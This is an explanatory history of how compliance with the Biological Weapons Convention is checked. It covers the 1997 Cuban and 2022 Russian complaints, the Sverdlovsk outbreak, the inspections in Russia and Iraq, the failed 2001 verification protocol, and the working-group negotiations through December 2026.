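Article V did not create a meeting at which a state could put its case, so the review conferences of 1986 and 1991 developed one. A state party sends a request to the depositaries (Britain, Russia and the United States). They must inform all the other parties immediately and hold an informal meeting within 30 days to discuss arrangements. The formal consultative meeting must follow within 60 days of the request. Any state party can therefore demand a hearing that no permanent member of the Security Council can veto, although the meeting cannot order an inspection.

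The United States had raised the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk with Moscow directly, and nobody used the formal procedure until Cuba did in 1997. *Cuba BW allegations* (1997), published in *Trust & Verify*, the newsletter of the London research group VERTIC, summarised the charge. On 21 October 1996 a crop-spraying aircraft operated by the US State Department crossed Cuba. According to the Cuban authorities, the crew of a Cuban airliner saw it apparently spraying an unknown substance. On 18 December the first signs of *Thrips palmi*, an insect that feeds on crops, appeared in the region below the flight path. The insect, which is native to Asia, had already reached Haiti and other parts of the Caribbean, but the infested area in Cuba was 600 kilometres from the part of the country nearest to those places.

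The United States said the pilot had noticed the airliner and released smoke to show his position. In May 1997 it added that the tank normally used for spraying had been full of fuel for the long flight. Cuba answered with a technical report in June and then took the case to a consultative meeting instead of the Security Council, where the United States could have vetoed an investigation.

The meeting took place in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. According to a radio report archived by the Federation of American Scientists, Soutar confirmed that the plane had crossed Cuba and that there was an infestation. The meeting could not establish a causal link between them, and delegates saw no need at that stage for a field investigation, so they had to choose between two governments' accounts of the flight.

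They also disagreed about what Article V required. According to the *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997), some states thought there had not been enough time to resolve every question, while others thought the meeting itself had fulfilled the duty to consult and co-operate. The participants agreed to send written observations, including from their technical experts, to Soutar and six vice-chairmen, who would try to clarify the matter by the end of the year. They did not settle it, and Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, calls the outcome inconclusive.

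### Russia's complaints of 2022

The second consultative meeting came 25 years later, during the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Russia had accused Ukraine and the United States of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, and had raised the accusation several times in the Security Council. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Council in March that the organisation knew of no such programme. Russia sent Washington a diplomatic note on 13 June, judged the reply inadequate, and requested a formal meeting on 29 June.

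The depositaries narrowly met the deadlines, holding the informal meeting after 28 days and opening the formal one after 58, with a short procedural session on 26 August. The substantive discussion began on 5 September and took place in private, without summary records, but states could publish their own papers, and more than 70 are available. Lentzos notes that the official record from 1997 contains only the procedural report and a follow-up letter.

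Russia concentrated on an American patent that it said had possible uses in biological warfare, Ukrainian culture collections that it said had little to do with the diseases common in the country, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and money from the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The Russian Foreign Ministry's written *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) began with the legal basis for American-funded projects, a 2005 agreement between the Pentagon and Ukraine's health ministry.

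The United States and Ukraine replied that the projects were public health and threat reduction work. The American ambassador to the UN later pointed out that Russia had itself taken part in such co-operation for nearly two decades. Norway's representative told the Council that Russia's own documents strongly suggested a peaceful purpose. These replies are persuasive because Russia produced no evidence of a weapon and relied on activities that have ordinary civilian explanations.

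Most governments that took a position rejected the charges. Lentzos counted 42 states that did so and 12 that took no side but supported the convention and its consultation process. Eight, including China, Cuba and Iran, supported Russia's use of the procedure and thought questions remained, but none joined Russia in alleging a breach. Another 25 attended without publishing a view. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) nevertheless contains no verdict. It records that "no consensus was reached", which was inevitable because Russia and the states it accused all had to agree. Its thanks to the parties for clarifying their positions are worded almost the same as in the 1997 report.

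Russia then became the first country to invoke Article VI. According to Security Council Report (2022), it argued in a letter of 24 October to the Security Council that Ukraine and the United States had not given the "necessary explanations". It attached a 310-page dossier containing the same information that states had seen in Geneva. Russia also submitted a draft resolution to create a commission of inquiry that would include all fifteen Council members, Russia and the United States among them, and report by 30 November.

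The Council voted on 2 November (verbatim record in UN Security Council, *Threats to international peace and security*, 2022). Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the ten elected members abstained. The resolution failed because it received only two of the nine votes it needed. If it had received nine, the three votes against would have counted as vetoes.

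The abstaining countries gave reasons that are relevant to any future complaint. Mexico did not object in principle to an investigation under Article VI, but said that Russia had not supplied credible evidence and that a commission could not do the work in 28 days. It also thought that Russia should not sit on a body judging its own complaint. It cited as a better model the commission that the Council set up in 1999 to inspect Iraq, which had a detailed mandate. Norway wanted to avoid setting a bad precedent. According to the summary in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), Ghana's delegate called for "a compelling prima facie case" before any formal investigation. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger one.

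These are reasonable conditions, but Article VI includes only the request for evidence. Governments had to decide whether the evidence justified an inquiry while also choosing sides in a war, a combination the Dutch had tried to prevent in 1971. A well-founded complaint against a permanent member would go through the same procedure and could then be vetoed.

The British draft would not have helped Russia or its opponents much. Russia's complaint was mainly about laboratories in another country, so it would have gone to the Council under that draft too. The case was closer to what Hainworth had warned about, accusations of production without proof. Independent experts might have dismissed the charges with more authority than a divided meeting could, but only if the Council had agreed to send them.

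Russia promised to pursue the matter at the review conference that opened later that month. CBW Events' *The Final Document of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) records that the conference dropped its usual article-by-article review because delegates could not agree on its contents. No third consultative meeting or second complaint under Article VI appears to have followed.

### The Secretary-General's separate mechanism

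A victim of a biological attack now also has an option outside the convention. In 1987 the UN established the Secretary-General's Mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical, biological or toxin weapons, and the Security Council endorsed it the following year. Any UN member can request an investigation, and the Secretary-General can then send a fact-finding mission without a Security Council vote, much as Britain had proposed in 1969. The mechanism relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate in advance rather than a standing inspectorate. Its best-known mission, to Syria in 2013, investigated chemical weapons.

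The review conferences of 1991 and 1996 linked the Secretary-General's mechanism to Articles V and VI. States parties agreed to consult about allegations of use and to "cooperate fully" with the Secretary-General's investigations. Article III of Britain's draft would have made such co-operation a treaty obligation, but states parties promised it only in conference declarations. After the vote in 2022, Norway's representative said that Russia's conduct showed why the mechanism had to remain independent and free of the Security Council's veto.

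The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism covers only alleged use, so a state that suspects another of secretly producing biological weapons must still persuade the Security Council to investigate. When Russia brought its complaint about Ukrainian laboratories to the Council in October 2022, a UN disarmament official told members that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

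## Did the negotiators' reasoning hold up, and can verification be added?

The 1971 negotiators accepted an unverified ban largely because they thought biological weapons had little military value. Soviet leaders disagreed. In 1973 and 1974, after signing the convention but before it took effect, they set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made vaccines and medicines openly and worked on weapons in secret. Its deputy head, Kanatjan Alibekov, left for the United States in 1992 and took the name Ken Alibek. He estimated that about 60,000 people worked in the whole Soviet programme at its peak.

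Alibek wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans had kept their own programme and were lying about it. The Soviet government had no better way to check Nixon's renunciation than the US government had to check Soviet compliance.

British officials had worried more about small countries, and the convention did better with them. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the treaty's meetings for two decades, writes in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that biological weapons did not spread as widely as many had feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. The weapons' unreliability, which put off the American military in 1969, may also have limited their spread.

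### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, began to fall ill with anthrax, and at least 66 died. The city had a military microbiology centre called Compound 19. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, and the KGB confiscated hospital records.

Rumours reached the West through the Russian émigré press. In March 1980, while the first review conference was meeting in Geneva, the United States asked the Soviet Union for an explanation under Article V. Within days, the Soviet government repeated that the cause was bad meat and refused to discuss it further. The United States did not take the matter to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

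The official explanation had some basis, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock in the region. Meselson considered it plausible for years, and in 1988 Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in person.

The evidence against the contaminated meat explanation came from inside Russia. Two pathologists in the city, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden tissue samples and notes from their autopsies. In 1993 they and American colleagues published findings from 42 victims, whose injuries showed that they had inhaled the bacteria. Meselson took a team to the city, interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been in the days before they fell ill. The team reported in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from Compound 19. Animals had died in villages further along the same line, and the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April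 1979. Contaminated meat could hardly have produced that pattern, and the team concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the military centre.

An escape alone does not prove a breach, because the convention allows defensive work with anthrax. The remaining evidence came from Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, who acknowledged early in 1992 that Russia had inherited an offensive programme and banned it by decree in April. In May he told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the outbreak. The United States had waited twelve years for a truthful answer to its question under Article V, and got one only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

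### What visitors saw in Russia

Western governments knew little about Biopreparat until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The British and American governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 a team of their experts visited four Biopreparat sites.

The hosts had plenty of time to prepare for the visit. At Obolensk, near Moscow, they kept the visitors out of some areas. At the Vector institute in Siberia, a staff member told David Kelly, a British microbiologist, that the institute was working with smallpox, which it was not supposed to have. Senior managers then denied this. The team found no weapons, but the buildings were too large and too heavily protected for the work the hosts described, and the visitors left convinced that they had seen part of an offensive programme.

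This is fairly good evidence that inspectors can recognise a large programme from its buildings and its staff's mistakes. It is weaker evidence that routine inspections would work, because Pasechnik had told the visitors where to go and what to ask. Without him, they might have mistaken the same institutes for an oversized vaccine industry.

Inspections can reassure the inspectors without changing their government's policy. Alibek was on the Soviet team that made a return visit to the United States in December 1991. He found disused or converted buildings at Fort Detrick, Pine Bluff and the army's test site in Utah, and concluded that the American programme had ended. According to his memoir, his superiors still wanted a report that it was continuing.

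In September 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed on visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, subject to the protection of commercial secrets. The agreement gave inspectors stronger powers than most governments would accept in a treaty open to all countries. Western teams visited more Russian plants in 1993 and 1994, including some with far more production capacity than their civilian work seemed to need. Russian teams visited drug companies in the United States and Britain, including the American company Pfizer, whose experience reportedly helped turn the American drug industry against inspections.

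The three governments could not agree on rules for military sites, and the visits ended in the mid-1990s. Western inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, including Compound 19. Since 2021, the US State Department has said in its compliance reports that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies. Visits limited to civilian sites cannot settle this dispute.

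### What UN inspectors found in Iraq

The UN's inspectors in Iraq had much greater powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and created a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the biological and chemical part. The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, fly over the country, seize documents, question officials and ask foreign suppliers what Iraq had bought. Economic sanctions were to continue until Iraq complied, and the United States and its allies were ready to use force.

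Iraq at first denied having any biological weapons programme. When the first biological team arrived in August 1991, officials admitted to some military research and called it defensive. That autumn inspectors visited al-Hakam, which had been Iraq's main production plant, and the Iraqis said it was for making animal feed. The inspectors were suspicious but could not prove otherwise, and the plant stayed open for more than four years.

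UNSCOM eventually made its case largely from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported many tonnes of nutrients for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have used. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents, but it did not admit putting them into weapons until August, after Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. UNSCOM had al-Hakam demolished in 1996.

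The inspectors then struggled to confirm that Iraq's biological weapons were gone. Iraq said that it had destroyed its stocks in 1991, but it had kept few records to prove it, and UNSCOM could never confirm the claim. A second UN team worked in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003 and found no sign of a revived programme. The United States and Britain still invaded, partly on the grounds that Iraq had such a programme. In 2004 the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that Iraq had apparently destroyed its undeclared stocks soon after the Gulf War. It found no direct evidence of plans for a new programme after 1996.

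In 2003 the UN inspectors in Iraq came closer to the truth than the intelligence agencies did, but they could not offer the certainty that Washington and London demanded. In the early 1990s inspectors had needed four years to prove that a large programme had existed, even with better access than any treaty is likely to give. Iraq had signed the convention in 1972 but did not ratify it until June 1991, when the Security Council required it to. Because it was not a state party when it built its weapons, a verification system for the convention would not have covered it.

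### Twenty-one measures and a protocol

Sverdlovsk and the Gulf War revived interest in verification, and in 1991 a review conference asked government experts to study it from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group, known as VEREX, met in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures. Some would work from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images and monitoring of scientific publications. Others would require access to a site, such as inspections, interviews, audits, sampling and permanent monitoring.

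CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) quotes the VEREX experts' conclusion of September 1993 that "some of the potential verification measures" would make the convention more effective. The experts did not think any single measure was enough, but they had more hope for combinations. For example, visiting inspectors can check what a site has declared, and an audit can show whether a factory's purchases match its products. This was a more hopeful answer than Britain's in 1968, but Britain had asked whether inspectors could show that nobody was cheating, while VEREX asked whether any measures would help.

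The old technical difficulty remained. Inspectors can check a nuclear or chemical plant by comparing how much material enters and leaves it. As Guthrie points out, this is hard in biology because living organisms reproduce and die. A state could destroy a culture before a visit and grow it again afterwards from a tiny sample.

In 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Talks began in 1995, and by the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. States would have had to declare their defence programmes, high-security laboratories and certain other facilities. A new organisation would have paid short visits to randomly selected declared sites, mainly to encourage accurate declarations. It could also have investigated suspected breaches, including at suspicious facilities, with the approval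 of an executive council in which no state had a veto. Under Article VI, by contrast, a permanent member of the Security Council that secretly produced biological weapons could veto an investigation of itself.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not accept the text and that no redrafting would change that. The United States argued mainly that the protocol would not detect cheating. Thousands of ordinary facilities could be misused, the declarations would cover only a few of them, and a government hiding a weapons programme would do the work elsewhere. The United States also argued that visits would expose its biological defences and the trade secrets of its drug and biotechnology companies, and that the text could weaken controls on exports to suspect countries.

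Supporters, including the European Union, replied that the protocol was meant to deter cheating and give governments a way to follow up suspicions, and that nobody had promised certainty. Under its rules on "managed access", a host could cover equipment or withhold documents unrelated to the convention, and chemical companies already operated under inspections required by the Chemical Weapons Convention. Critics added that American negotiators had worked to narrow the inspections that Washington was now calling too weak.

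The complaints that the same inspections were too weak and too intrusive can both be true. An inspector at a drug factory might learn a valuable manufacturing process and still learn nothing about a hidden laboratory in another town. The complaint about secrecy is harder to judge, because the United States had secrets of its own. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed several classified American biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had built a small germ plant from commercial equipment to see how easily a state or terrorist group could do the same. Officials called the work defensive and legal. Inspectors would have asked awkward questions about it, although the project also supported the American argument that small plants are hard to detect.

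The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so the American refusal stopped it. Several delegations wanted to continue without the United States, and Guthrie argues in CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) that they could have done so under a different rule. A protocol without the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have been much less useful, though it might have put pressure on Washington to join later. In December 2001 the United States tried to end the group's mandate, and the review conference adjourned for a year. The mandate still formally exists, but the group has not met since.

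### Useful checks or false assurance?

Supporters of verification now aim to make cheating harder and more likely to be discovered, rather than to prove that nobody anywhere is making biological weapons. A state that has to declare its laboratories and admit visitors can hide a weapons programme at a declared site, where a member of staff may reveal something by mistake, as at Vector, or at an undeclared site, whose discovery would be damaging even if nobody found a weapon there. Guthrie adds that governments have less reason to keep their declarations accurate if no inspector ever comes.

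In *Germ Gambits* (2011), Amy Smithson, an American specialist on chemical and biological weapons, finds encouragement in the UN inspections of Iraq. She argues that the inspectors gathered telling evidence early on, although they were new to the job and Iraq was working hard to deceive them. Genetic sequencing has also improved greatly since VEREX reported, which should make traces of an organism easier to identify, though it would not show why a laboratory had the organism.

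Opponents fear that a cheating government would cite a clean inspection report as proof of compliance. The Soviet Union prepared cover stories for its institutes, and inspectors with almost unlimited powers visited al-Hakam without exposing it as a weapons plant. Both main American parties have had doubts about the protocol. In December 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive it, on the grounds that it would not achieve meaningful verification. Spending more on inspections would not necessarily make their results more trustworthy.

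Much of this disagreement arises because people have different kinds of programme in mind. Inspectors who could enter military sites would have had a reasonable chance of becoming suspicious of a programme as large as the Soviet one. They would have little chance of finding a few people in a rented laboratory. Inspections can give false assurance, but the West was too confident about the Soviet Union in the 1980s without any inspections. Inspectors could reduce the danger by reporting what they had seen and what the host had refused to show them, instead of certifying compliance. Governments would still need their own intelligence and have to decide how much doubt they could accept.

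### The working group since 2022

Verification returned to the formal agenda in 2022, when the ninth review conference set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group covers seven topics, including compliance and verification, and it too works by consensus. The conference hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025.

By August 2025 most delegations had accepted that the group would not design a verification system itself. They wanted this done by a further working group, open to all states parties and meeting for 20 days a year. The convention's small secretariat estimated that this new group would cost about $600,000 a year, equal to roughly 30 per cent of the treaty's annual budget. Delegations broadly agreed that verification should start with national declarations, which an international body would evaluate, but they disagreed about what should come next.

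The chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer of Brazil, circulated a proposed mandate on 1 October. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed that the new group consider mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations of suspected breaches and a possible permanent organisation. The draft also encouraged governments to try out measures with industry and report the results. It would protect national security and intellectual property, the two concerns the United States had raised in 2001.

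The session of December 2025 ended without a final report. Delegates had reached only page 21 of a 29-page draft and had agreed on about half of the text. Guthrie blamed Iran for repeatedly reopening points on which it had no support. In late 2024, Russia had already blocked a plan for a special conference to approve new bodies for scientific advice and international co-operation. Russia's objections to the role of observers have also prevented the annual meetings of states parties from discussing substantive matters since 2022.

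Iran's objections are partly about trade. It wants the convention to do more against sanctions and the refusal of export licences, which it sees as breaches of the promise in Article X to share biology for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. Russia's aims are less clear, but it seems to Guthrie that Russia uses procedural objections to prevent discussion of substance.

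The United States has also been difficult. In February 2026, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), there was a clear consensus that the next review conference should set up the verification group. The United States wanted the group to concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban the weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some wanted to include Article X. Delegations also disagreed over whether every verification measure had to be legally binding, and in August the United States questioned the use of "legally binding" in the draft. The United States has its own proposal to use artificial intelligence to help verify the convention. It presented the idea at a side event in December 2025, but many aspects remained unresolved (CBW Events, 2025).

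Delegations made some progress on scope at the August 2026 session. A Dutch diplomat proposed that the new group should discuss prohibited activities first, then agents and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. This follows the order of Article I, and the meeting accepted it without objection, according to a United Nations transcript of 21 August. By the end of the session delegations had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the report, but no state is bound by any paragraph until all of them accept the complete text. The remaining disputes included export controls, which NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) singled out as deeply contested, and the use of consensus in the bodies that would follow.

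Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish the report. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged them to reach consensus that week, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that they were still discussing how to proceed on verification. Even if they agree, the 2027 review conference would only set up the new group. Under the 2025 draft, that group would report to the following review conference, which Meyer expects in 2032, unless states parties call a special conference sooner.
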